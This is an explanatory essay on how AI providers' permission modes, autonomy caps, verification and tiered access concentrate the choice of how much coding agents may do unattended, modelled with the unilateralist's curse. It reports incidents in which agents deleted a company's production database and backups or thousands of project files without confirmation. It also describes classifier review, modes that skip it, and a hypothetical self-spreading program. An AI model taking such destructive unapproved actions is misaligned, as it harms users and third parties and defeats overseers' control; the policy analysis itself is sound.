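# How AI providers' autonomy limits and tiered access shift the decision to delegate from users to a few firms

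## Background: who decides what an AI agent may do alone

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running commands on a computer, browsing websites or sending messages. The delegation decision is the choice of how much an agent may do before a person approves the next step. Users and their employers make part of this decision, but a large part is made by providers, the companies that train AI models and offer access to them. Providers set their products' default behavior, decide which uses to permit, and choose which customers must prove who they are before getting a less restricted model. It is unclear how much of the delegation decision this moves from millions of users to a few firms, and whether fewer deciders make fewer harmful choices.

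When a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a software project, the agent may try to delete a folder of old files. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a setting called the permission mode determines which actions need approval, and from whom or what. In Manual mode, the developer approves or refuses the command. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews the command instead, and its standard rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session began. In bypassPermissions mode, almost every command runs immediately without review. The developer's employer may also have decided in advance what the agent can do. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, a guide for companies that use its coding agent Codex, includes a sample rule that administrators can use to forbid the standard delete command and point developers to a narrower one.

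These approvers have different information, which matters most when a request is vague. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", branches being parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A developer who reads such a command knows what they meant by the request. An administrator writes a rule in advance, for every employee, without seeing the request. The classifier works from the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from it, so that the agent's arguments cannot get a command approved.

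### The layers of control

Between the provider's training run and the developer's keyboard, the deletion can meet a limit at five points.

| Layer | Who controls it | What it settles for the deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model training | The provider | Whether the model tends to propose the deletion, or to check first |
| API terms | The provider | What the customer has agreed to use the model for |
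| Product default | The company that makes the product | Who or what reviews the command if the developer has chosen nothing |
| Administrator's setting | The employer | Whether the developer may turn the review off, or run the command at all |
| User's choice | The developer | Which of the remaining modes applies, and the answer to any prompt |

OpenAI sets out what it wants training to achieve in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that gives each instruction a level of authority, whether it comes from OpenAI, from a developer who builds on the model or from a user. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Training makes this behavior more likely but does not enforce it as a technical block would. OpenAI acknowledges that its production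 models do not yet fully match the Spec, partly because no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use.

Limits in the software around the model are firmer. OpenAI builds Codex's security controls from a sandbox and an approval policy. The sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network, and the approval policy determines when it must ask. An agent that cannot reach the network cannot delete a branch on a remote server, even if its user carelessly approves the deletion, whereas without a sandbox the approval policy is the only one of these controls left.

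Developers use an API to send requests to a provider's model from their own software. The API's terms are a contract that binds the customer but does not stop a command from running.

The model's provider does not always own the product layer. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes an incident in which Cursor, a coding agent built by a separate company, was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A provider that sells its model to other software makers therefore gives up some control over what the agent may do alone by default, unless it writes conditions into its terms.

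Employers set the next layer of rules. Anthropic lets an organisation deploy settings to every developer's machine that override the developer's own, except for a few security settings where a stricter value from the developer still applies. Users decide what remains, so a developer's approval has effect only where no other layer has ruled the action out. For instance, when command rules from different sources conflict, Codex applies the most restrictive one.

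### Defaults, usage policies and verification requirements

Providers influence the decision to delegate mainly through defaults, usage policies and verification requirements. A default is the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing. A usage policy is a provider's statement of what customers may do with its models. Under a verification requirement, customers must prove who they are and what they want the model for before the provider loosens its safeguards. The provider's process for checking this is a verification programme. It allows tiered access, in which different classes of customer get different capabilities or safeguards.

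The instruments affect different people. Defaults constrain users who never open the settings. Usage policies constrain customers who choose to comply and those the provider catches breaking the rules. Verification excludes anyone who cannot or will not identify themselves.

An autonomy cap is a limit that the provider sets on what an agent may do without approval, whatever the user prefers. A default is a limit that applies unless the user changes it. The two can look identical on screen, since both may make the agent stop and ask for approval.

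Employers, one layer below the provider, can set both kinds of limit in Codex. Administrators choose starting values, which OpenAI calls "managed defaults". A developer can change these during a session, but Codex restores them at the next launch. Developers cannot override "requirements". If a developer's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex falls back to a permitted value and notifies the developer. However, Codex fetches the requirements that employers store in OpenAI's cloud on a "best-effort basis", and if the download fails and the machine has no valid copy, Codex runs without them.

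Caps that a provider imposes on everyone are harder to find in these products. One example is in Claude Code's auto mode, which goes back to asking the developer for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. No setting changes those numbers. But the cap applies only in auto mode, and a developer can avoid it by starting a session in bypassPermissions mode, which doesn't use the classifier.

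A stronger example is the deletion of critical folders, such as the user's home directory or the root of the file system. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed these deletions among the actions that no mode approved automatically, not even bypassPermissions. From version 2.1.311, a developer can turn off the approval prompt in that mode by launching the program with a variable whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions". This change turned the cap into a default and gave users back a small decision that Anthropic had made for all of them. Even before the change, the cap limited only what developers could delegate, because they could always delete the folders by typing the command themselves.

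### Limits on autonomy and limits on subject matter

Providers also restrict the subjects their models will help with. These subject-matter limits cover dangerous knowledge or skills, such as how to break into computer systems or modify a pathogen, and they apply even when the model only writes text and a person reads every word. Autonomy limits restrict what a model may do without that human review. For example, deleting a folder is a harmless subject, but letting an agent do it is risky if nobody checks the command first.

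OpenAI's Model Spec contains hard rules that neither developers nor users can override. These are mostly prohibitions, and they cover behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the chain of command. Outside such categories, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to obey users and developers. The company revised the Spec in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* list no change to that principle.

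The Spec asks agents to weigh side effects rather than prohibiting them. An agent should avoid irreversible actions where it can, keep its actions in proportion to the goal and avoid bad surprises, and it should balance these aims against finishing the task quickly and well. This guidance should allow an agent to delete a particular folder when clearly told to, but an agent should refuse to help make a bomb no matter who asks.

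Some limits concern only autonomy. By default, for example, Claude Code's classifier blocks the launch of another agent that would run without human approval or a sandbox, whatever its task. Other cases involve both autonomy and subject matter, such as an agent that probes a company's network for weaknesses overnight, unattended. Confusing autonomy with subject matter can lead to misreading the evidence, because a provider that requires identity documents before it allows help with hacking has centralized a decision about subject matter but may still let every customer run the agent unattended.

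### The unilateralist's curse

The number of deciders matters because a harmful act tends to happen too often when any one of many well-meaning deciders can do it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this statistical effect, the unilateralist's curse. In one example, twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen judge the idea too risky, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, which affects the whole world. For AI agents, a decider is a person or firm that can grant an agent a given level of autonomy without anyone else's consent.

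In the model, V* is the true value of an option to everyone it affects, so a harmful option has a negative V*. Each of N deciders sees only an estimate of this value, V* + d, where d is a random error. The errors are independent and share a distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. A decider acts if their estimate is positive.

For a harmful option the estimate is positive only when the error is large enough to cancel the harm, that is, when d is greater than −V*. The derivation takes three steps:

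- One decider wrongly acts with probability 1 − F(−V*), and correctly holds back with probability F(−V*).
- Because the errors are independent, all N deciders hold back with probability F(−V*)^N.
- At least one therefore acts with probability 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Suppose V* = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then F(1) is about 0.84, so a single decider acts on the harmful option about 16% of the time. With two deciders, the chance that at least one acts is 29%. It rises to about 50% with four, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. Options that are clearly bad are safer only while the group is small. At V* = −3, a single decider acts about once in 740 tries, but with a thousand deciders the chance that at least one acts is 74%.

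Nobody in the model is selfish, reckless or biased. Their errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, so the average estimate of a large group would be close to the truth. But the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and it rises further above the truth as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who has overvalued the goods. Under all their remedies, deciders hold back in some way, by pooling information, discounting their own optimism or deferring to the group.

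Having fewer deciders makes it more likely that a good option is refused. At V* = +1, a single decider wrongly refuses about 16% of the time, whereas at least one of four deciders will almost certainly go ahead. The unilateralist's curse also has a reverse form, in which any one party can block an initiative. The outcome then depends on the most pessimistic estimate, and good initiatives fail too often. A single user is in this second situation, since either the administrator's rule or the classifier can be enough to block a deletion. Across all users, the original curse applies, because one permissive user is enough for the deletion to happen somewhere.

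The model applies to agent autonomy only if giving an agent autonomy can harm people other than the user, and if users make mistakes independently of one another.

Of two reported deletions, one meets the first condition and the other does not. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relayed a developer's allegation, in a Reddit post since deleted, that Claude Code had removed 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer had been working on those files, so the person who ran the agent bore the reported loss. In the Cursor incident, Leib reported, the agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to run their business. It hit a problem with its credentials and deleted a storage volume, erasing the company's live database and the volume's backups in about nine seconds, without any confirmation step.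 The hosting company later restored the data, but the disruption lasted some 30 hours. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, records harm both to PocketOS and to its customers, who had no part in deciding how much the agent could do alone.

Independence is more doubtful. If a million users leave the same default in place, they all adopt one judgment, the product maker's, along with any error in it. The N in the formula counts separate judgments, so it can be far smaller than the number of accounts.

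The formula also measures only the chance that somebody acts, which is the right quantity when a single act does all the damage, as with the sulphate particles. In cases like the PocketOS deletion, each grant of too much autonomy has its own victims. If a thousand users decide separately, each with a 16% chance of wrongly granting too much, about 160 of them will do so. If one firm with the same chance of error decides for all of them, all thousand agents get too much autonomy 16% of the time, and otherwise none do. The average is still about 160. For separate harms, centralizing the decision therefore lowers the expected damage only if the firm judges better than its users. For a harm that any one agent could cause for everyone, moving from a thousand independent deciders to one cuts the chance that somebody grants too much autonomy from near certainty to 16%, even if the firm judges no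 better than its users.

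## The case that a few deciders are safer than millions

The argument for letting a few firms limit what agents may do is strongest for harms that one badly supervised agent could do to everyone. The model of the unilateralist's curse may understate this danger, because nobody in the model is selfish. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight gains the hours saved but may bear little of any damage to others. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper, that self-interested deciders may overestimate an option's value to themselves, or judge it correctly when the common good favors the opposite choice.

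### Why users cannot easily fix the problem themselves

Even for small groups, Bostrom and colleagues have doubts about two of their own remedies, deliberating together and adjusting one's own estimate.

Deciders can pool their data and reasoning before anyone acts, in the hope of reaching agreement. This takes time and money, and the deciders may be unable to identify one another. People often still disagree after a full briefing, and sharing the information can itself be dangerous. The heads of a few laboratories might manage to deliberate this way, but millions of strangers choosing settings on their own computers could not.

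People can adjust their own estimates without contacting anyone else. Careful bidders at an auction do this when they offer less than they think the item is worth. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to researchers who must each decide whether to write a risky paper. One researcher's choice makes a difference only if nobody else would write the paper. In that case, the others have presumably all judged it harmful, and the researcher has no reason to think they are all wrong.

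But if everyone stayed silent on these grounds, no one could learn what the others thought from their silence, and each researcher could go back to trusting their own judgment. In the stable outcome, researchers who favor the paper write it only some of the time. Suppose there are fifteen researchers, each person's impression is right 75% of the time, and each wants the paper written only if it is more likely to be good than bad. Then a researcher with a favorable impression should write it about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, someone still writes a harmful paper about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone simply follows their impression. A majority vote would make the wrong choice less than 2% of the time.

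Bostrom and colleagues calculate the ideal adjustment for deciders who act only when their estimate exceeds a threshold T. They assume that the true values of options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that errors do too. The best threshold for N deciders, T_opt(N), is the T that maximizes the group's expected result:

∫ V · P(V) · [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

P(V) describes how common options of value V are, and the bracketed term is the chance that at least one decider acts. A lone decider should act on any positive estimate, so the threshold is 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 for two deciders and 1 for four. For a million, the same formula gives about 4.9.

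To apply this rule, users would need to know roughly how many others are deciding, how large everyone's errors tend to be, and whether the others follow it too. Someone choosing a permission mode knows almost none of this. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that people can reason this way in practice, partly because they can seldom put a number on the value of a real option.

Under the remaining remedy, deciders keep their opinions but defer on what to do, for example to laws, customs or a majority vote. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following year. Deciders who cannot communicate can imagine a vote, so a user would grant an agent more autonomy only if they believed that most other users would do the same. This works only if people can guess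 one another's views, and it can fail if a few ignore the rule.

### Letting one arbitrary member decide

Under the simplest form of deference, the "tallest decides" norm, the tallest person able to act decides for the whole group. Height has nothing to do with good judgment, but the norm removes the group's bias towards action because one arbitrary person's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. At V* = −1, the tallest of a million people wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time, the same rate as a lone decider. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the norm does not protect against the tallest person's errors and biases, and that people are very unlikely to accept it.

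A provider's autonomy cap has the same effect without each user's consent, because the provider builds the limit into its product and users no longer have the choice. Coding agents currently have few such caps, so this is mainly an argument about what providers could do. A cap also binds only the provider's customers, some of whom may leave and get a similar model elsewhere.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose that granting agents a certain level of autonomy has a value of −3, and that a single grant is enough to cause the full harm. If each user has about a 1 in 740 chance of wrongly granting it, about 1,350 of a million independent users would do so, and it is almost certain that at least one would. If five firms decide instead, with independent errors as large as the users', the chance that at least one firm makes the grant is 1 − F(3)^5, or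 about 0.7%.

This gain depends on how harmful the option is. At V* = −1, the chance that at least one of five firms gets it wrong is 58%. At V* = −6, the chance that any of a million users gets it wrong is only about 0.1%, because hardly anyone makes such a large mistake. Having fewer deciders helps most between these extremes, when most people would recognize the option as bad but a few in a large crowd would misjudge it.

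The unilateralist's curse can also arise among five firms. Bostrom and colleagues note that if every country defers to national law, the nation with the most favorable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. The most permissive firm could similarly settle the outcome for all. A majority vote among the five would cut the chance of a wrong grant at V* = −1 from 58% to about 3%, but the firms, which are competitors, would have to agree to be bound by it. The calculation also leaves out any bias that the firms share.

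### Making users clear a higher bar

A verification programme leaves part of the decision with users, but acting on it takes more effort. They may have to show an identity document, explain what they want the model for and wait for a reply. A user who expects only a small benefit from a less restricted agent may not bother. The extra effort raises T, the estimate a user must hold before acting, whereas a cap lowers N.

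A million users would need a lot of friction. The table continues the example with V* = −3. Its last column shows the share of users who would accept a different, beneficial grant with a value of +1.

| Threshold T | Expected wrong grants among a million users | Chance of at least one | Users who accept the beneficial grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,350 | Almost certain | 84% |
| 1 | 32 | Almost certain | 50% |
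| 2 | 0.29 | 25% | 16% |
| 2.7 | 0.006 | 0.6% | 4% |

A threshold of 1 is ideal for four deciders but gives a million very little protection. A million users would need a threshold of about 2.7 to match the five firms, and at that level more than 95% of them would turn down the beneficial grant. In the original model, these refusals lose little because one person's action secures the whole benefit for everyone. With AI agents, most of the benefit goes to the user who runs the agent, so each refusal loses some benefit.

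Real verification may add much less friction than this. Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) puts the one-time cost of an identity check at under $2 per user. He expects such checks mainly to deter misuse and leave a record for investigators. They may well put off people with something to hide, but the curse comes from well-meaning people who overestimate the benefits, and the most optimistic of them are the least likely to be discouraged by a small cost.

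Verification also lowers N, the number of deciders, if it excludes people, but it would have to exclude almost everyone to reduce the risk much. If 99% of the million users failed the check or gave up, at least one of the remaining 10,000 would still almost certainly make the wrong grant. The chance that at least one does so falls to one half only when about 500 independent deciders are left.

### Proposals for structured and tiered access

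Proposals for restricting access to AI models have mostly aimed to prevent misuse, not over-optimism. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an arrangement in which developers keep control of a model and let people use it at arm's length, to stop dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available while preserving access to safe ones. Developers must restrict how people use the system and stop them from modifying it to get around the restrictions.

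Wybitul argues that providers should also consider who the user is, because many questions, such as which features of a virus human antibodies recognize, are harmless or dangerous depending on who is asking and why. His system would refuse these questions by default and answer them for people with the right credentials. An identity check might be enough for moderately risky biology, while the riskiest topics would require a biosafety certificate. He estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But this system limits subject matter, and a certificate showing that someone can handle dangerous knowledge is weak evidence that they will supervise an agent well.

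*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI for cyber defense, recommends tightening access as a model's hacking abilities grow. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to medium-risk ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few selected defenders. In one scheme, the operator of a very capable system, perhaps a government, runs simulated attacks on behalf of other organizations, which learn where their defenses are weak without controlling the agent. This reduces the number of deciders while still spreading the benefits, which friction alone does poorly.

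However, according to the report, managed access is complicated to run, and strict limits can leave defenders exposed to attackers who have obtained similar tools elsewhere.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) treats autonomy as a reason in itself to restrict access. It proposes three tiers: open systems for learning, more controlled systems for research and development, and frontier systems for vetted organizations only. Each system goes in the highest tier indicated by any one of four factors: its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record.

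The autonomy scale runs from 0 to 4. At level 2, a system carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints. At level 3, it works for long periods with delegated authority to act in the outside world. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the top tier even if its capability alone would not, because autonomy makes any single misuse or malfunction more consequential. Access to the top tier requires identification and logging, and the operator can revoke it.

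Toh and Jain assign tiers to systems, but users can change how autonomous a system is. A developer who approves each command in Claude Code's Manual mode is using it at roughly level 1. In bypassPermissions mode, the same model can work at level 3. To keep such a product in a lower tier, someone would have to limit the modes available in that tier.

Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to define the tiers and oversee access, because developers who rate their own systems face no outside check. They accept that restricting frontier models puts capability in fewer hands. They also expect some models to leak and some developers to release theirs anyway, so they claim only that tiers would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive.

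### What firms can do that users cannot

Providers may also have better information than their users. A user whose agent deletes the wrong branches learns from one accident, but a provider can learn from accidents across all its customers, as Anthropic does with its incident log. Toh and Jain add that a provider hosting its own model can monitor usage, investigate abuse and update safeguards.

In the model of the curse, better information makes errors smaller. If a firm's errors were typically half as large as a user's, the firm would wrongly make a grant with V* = −1 about 2% of the time, compared with 16% for the user. Smaller errors matter most for separate harms, where having fewer deciders does not help by itself.

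Providers can also withdraw autonomy or access they have granted. Bostrom and colleagues consider the unilateralist's curse milder when people can undo an action, although undoing it uses up resources and the harm may come before anyone notices the problem. Withdrawal would limit a harm that builds up over weeks, but it would have come too late for the PocketOS database.

A government can also identify and regulate a few firms more easily than millions of users. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that in June 2026 Anthropic took two new models offline, days after unveiling them, to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks after the ban, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use one of the models, Mythos 5. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6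 Sol to approved customers at the government's request, but objected to making such a process the long-term default.

The government's role then appeared to grow. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a July CNBC report that the administration was dictating which organizations could use frontier models from the two companies. The White House called participation voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed. If one government approves every firm's customers, one decider on access can replace several. However, these decisions covered who could use a model and left open how much autonomy an approved customer could give it.

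A government that can regulate firms quickly may still write bad rules or shield them from scrutiny. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it.

Ordinary institutions may also be able to deal with most of the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. He makes exceptions for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories.

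Armstrong's argument supports caps on the most dangerous kinds of autonomy more than caps on routine ones. When the risk is that an agent deletes some files, backups and employers' rules can serve the same purpose as later drug testing. He also warns that a large technology company can release a harmful product to so many people at once that regulators struggle to remove it. He concludes that such companies should be especially wary of relying on their own first judgment.

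### When users make the same mistakes

The comparison between a million users and five firms assumes that their errors are independent. Bostrom and colleagues note in their 2013 working paper that real deciders are likely to have overlapping information, and that allowing for this makes the model far more complex. Users may read the same advice, watch the same demonstrations or copy one another's settings.

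A simple version of the problem splits each user's error into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. The table holds V* = −3 and the overall size of error fixed, and changes how much of the variation in errors comes from the shared part. The last column gives the effective N, the number of independent deciders who would pose the same risk.

| Share of variance common to all users | Chance that at least one of a million users makes the wrong grant | Effective N |
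| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Almost certain | 1,000,000 |
| Half | About 73% | About 950 |
| Nine-tenths | About 6% | About 47 |
| All | 0.13% | 1 |

When users share errors, the effective number of deciders is much smaller, so centralizing reduces risk by much less. If users share nine-tenths of the variance in their errors, moving to five independent firms still cuts the risk from about 6% to 0.7%. If they share all of it, the million users are equivalent to a single decider, and moving to five independent firms would raise the risk about fivefold. The two arrangements are equally risky when users share almost 99% of the variance.

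Users who keep the default make no judgment of their own, so a cap removes only the deciders who would have changed it. Even if only one in 200 of the million users changed the default independently, there would be 5,000 deciders, and the chance that at least one of them made the wrong grant would be over 99%.

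## The case that the least cautious users will go elsewhere

An autonomy cap takes the choice away from users who would have changed the default, but those users also have the most reason to leave. A developer who is sure an agent can safely run all night loses something they value under a cap, while one who already wants the agent to ask before deleting anything loses nothing. The first developer may switch to a more permissive provider or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run on their own or rented computers. Leakage is delegation that escapes a provider's limits because the user gets a model by another route. In the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic decider settles the outcome, so a cap could cover nearly every user and still miss the few who determine what happens.

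### How few leavers it takes

In the earlier example, a grant of autonomy has a value of −3, one grant causes the full harm, and about 1,350 of a million independent users wrongly favor it. Suppose a cap now covers all of them, and each of the 1,350 leaves for an uncapped service with probability q. This is an illustration, not an estimate from any study. The chance that none of them leaves is (1 − q)^1350, very close to exp(−1350q), so the chance that at least one leaves and makes the grant is about 1 − exp(−1350q).

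| Share q of would-be granters who leave | Expected number of leavers | Chance of at least one wrong grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005% | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.14 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 74% |
| 1% | 14 | Almost certain |

The cap barely reduces the risk here, even if 99% of would-be granters stay with the providers that apply it. To bring the risk down to 0.7%, the figure for five independent firms, only about one would-be granter in 200,000 could leave. The cap would work better if users shared errors, because would-be granters would then be concentrated in the rare cases where a common mistake misleads many users at once.

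### Why the leavers are not a typical sample

A provider that keeps 99.9% of its customers can infer little about q from that figure. Suppose 0.1% of all users, or 1,000 people, leave over price or missing features. Only one or two of them would make the wrong grant. Now suppose the cap causes another 5% of the users who would make the wrong grant to leave, about 68 people. Total departures rise only from 0.1% to 0.107%, which the provider would hardly notice, but q is now about 5%, nearly fifty times the overall departure rate.

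The would-be granters also differ in how much they value the option. About half of them put its value below +0.2, and a small inconvenience might keep them from leaving. The most optimistic of a million users typically puts it at about +1.8, although the true value is −3. The users most willing to go to the trouble of leaving are therefore those who overestimate the option most.

Bostrom and colleagues notice a similar effect when they ask who should vote on a risky initiative. People who judged it harmful early on may never have developed the means to carry it out, so those who can act are disproportionately in favor. One of their historical cases fits this pattern. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine, who believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War,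 pieced the mechanism together and published it. Anyone motivated enough could try to work out the secret, and opposing secrecy gave people a motive to do so.

Restrictions can provoke the act they are meant to prevent. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and where the government bans the relevant research. Someone who opposes the ban might publish the method to show that the ban does not work. Bostrom also describes an "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves. They have as much reason to avoid a capped service as the well-meaning optimists of the unilateralist's curse.

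Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied this reasoning in July 2026 to reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He said a ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic stood to gain from a ban, which makes his opposition more credible.

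### When one act is enough, and when harms add up

How much leakage matters depends on how individual harms combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) contrasts two rules for public goods. The usual assumption is that a community gets the sum of what its members provide, but under a weakest-link rule it gets only the smallest individual contribution. Safety from AI agents can follow either rule.

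Suppose a user lets an agent test their company's network overnight. To see how far an intruder could get, the agent writes a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and the program escapes onto the internet. One such release could harm everyone, and a second might add little harm. For harms like this, the number of users outside the cap matters, and 1% of 1,350 is still about 14 people. Bostrom and colleagues give a real example. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but the others' restraint made no difference once one grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two in 1859. The animals multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

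The harm from deletions like the one at PocketOS, by contrast, adds up across users, so a cap's benefit depends on how many users remain outside it. Suppose unsupervised agents would cause 10,000 such deletions a year. If 1% of users leave to avoid the cap and their accident rate is average, a cap that prevents every deletion among the rest leaves about 100, which is a large success. If those who leave have ten times the average accident rate, they account for 1,000 of the deletions, and the cap prevents 90% instead of 99%.

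Many dangers fall between these two cases, because a wrong grant of autonomy may only occasionally lead to disaster. If each wrong grant has a chance r of causing the full harm, the probability of disaster is 1 − exp(−1350qr), where q is the share of the 1,350 who make the grant. With r at 1% and no cap, all 1,350 make the grant and disaster is still almost certain. If 1% of them escape a cap, the probability is 13%, and if 0.1% escape, it is 1.3%. A leaky cap is worthless only if enough people escape it to make disaster nearly certain still. Showing that leakage makes a cap worthless therefore requires evidence about how dangerous one unsupervised agent is, as well as how many users leave.

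Harms that add up can also become much worse beyond a certain rate. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) worry less about a single catastrophic hack than about AI finding software flaws faster than developers can test and distribute fixes. Limits that slowed discovery to a rate developers could handle would be valuable even if many attacks still got through.

Frequent harms also warn governments before worse ones occur. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander predicts that costly hacks with open-weight models would lead governments to act long before the internet collapsed. He expects something similar with bioterrorism, since AI would make attacks twice as effective before making them a thousand times as effective. But he concedes that such attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that none might happen in between. Governments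 would then have no smaller attack to warn them before a catastrophic one.

### What leaving costs and what delay buys

Leaving takes money and skill, because users must buy or rent hardware, connect the model to tools and keep the setup working. This effort deters people much as the friction of a verification programme does. If it cancelled one unit of apparent benefit, only about 32 of the 1,350 would-be granters would still leave. Stopping nearly 98% of them would be plenty for harms that add up, but far too little for harms that a single act can cause.

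The alternatives may also be weaker. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by about eight months. A weaker agent may be unable to cause the worst harms, but it may also make more mistakes when nobody is watching it.

A user who leaves also escapes the provider's other safeguards. As Amodei notes, it is very hard to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and developers cannot withdraw them after release. A provider that drives away its most optimistic customers can no longer review their agents' commands or learn from their accidents. For some kinds of autonomy, a looser limit with monitoring could therefore be safer than a strict cap.

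The lag between a leading model gaining an ability and cheaper models matching it gives defenders time to prepare. Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the authorities must watch anyone with a large plot of land. More people can therefore get a given dangerous ability over time, even if every provider keeps its cap in place.

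Toner would use the buffer to strengthen infrastructure operators' security, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts of dangerous abilities so that preparations can start sooner. But she accepts that a single attack could be catastrophic and that the buffer might be too short.

The time gained by restricting access to AI does not protect anyone by itself. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for about two years. When the policy ended, many elderly people were still unvaccinated, the vaccines were less potent than Western ones, and a large wave of deaths followed. Hospitals and utilities could be similarly unprepared if nobody helps them use their access to AI to build working defenses.

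Some defenses will take longer than eight months to build. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) think defenders will probably come out ahead in the end. Phones and browsers are easy to patch, but cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are not, so there may first be "a few years of constant hacks". Amodei is more worried about biology, where capable models might help attackers quickly make a pandemic-level virus from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years.

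### Building defenses instead of restricting access

If people can get around restrictions, and the restrictions delay harm only briefly, society could put most of its effort into withstanding the harm. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes this case for resilience, which it defines as a system's capacity to deal with harm. It contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI.

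Their essay is mostly about misuse and government policy, but they also call nonproliferation a mindset that companies and individuals can adopt. Nonproliferation places control over AI as centrally as possible, with governments or model developers, whereas resilience usually leaves it as close to the end user as possible. One of their examples of the first is trusting AI systems that follow central policies, rather than users, to make safety decisions. A cap that no user can change fits this description more closely than Claude Code's classifier, which developers can avoid by choosing another mode.

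Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model can lack the information needed to recognize misuse. A scammer might ask it to collect public information about an employee and then to write a persuasive email. Neither request is harmful in itself, and the model cannot determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defenses where attacks arrive, such as email filters, browser protections and staff training. For users who carelessly give an agent autonomy, the equivalent would be a hosting company that keeps backups the agent cannot delete. These backups work whichever model the agent uses, so they remain just as effective when users switch to a less restrictive provider.

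They also doubt that restrictions can last. Many organizations publish their training methods, and costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh. A society that relied on restrictions would be badly prepared if a model's parameters leaked or its safeguards failed. If many products depended on the same model, one flaw could expose them all, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

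One of their premises supports caps. They expect accidents from poorly regulated AI to do most of their damage locally, as with nuclear power. If so, the total harm is mostly the sum of separate local harms, and a cap can prevent many of these even if some users go elsewhere. Their argument is stronger against restrictions meant to keep a dangerous ability from everyone who might misuse it.

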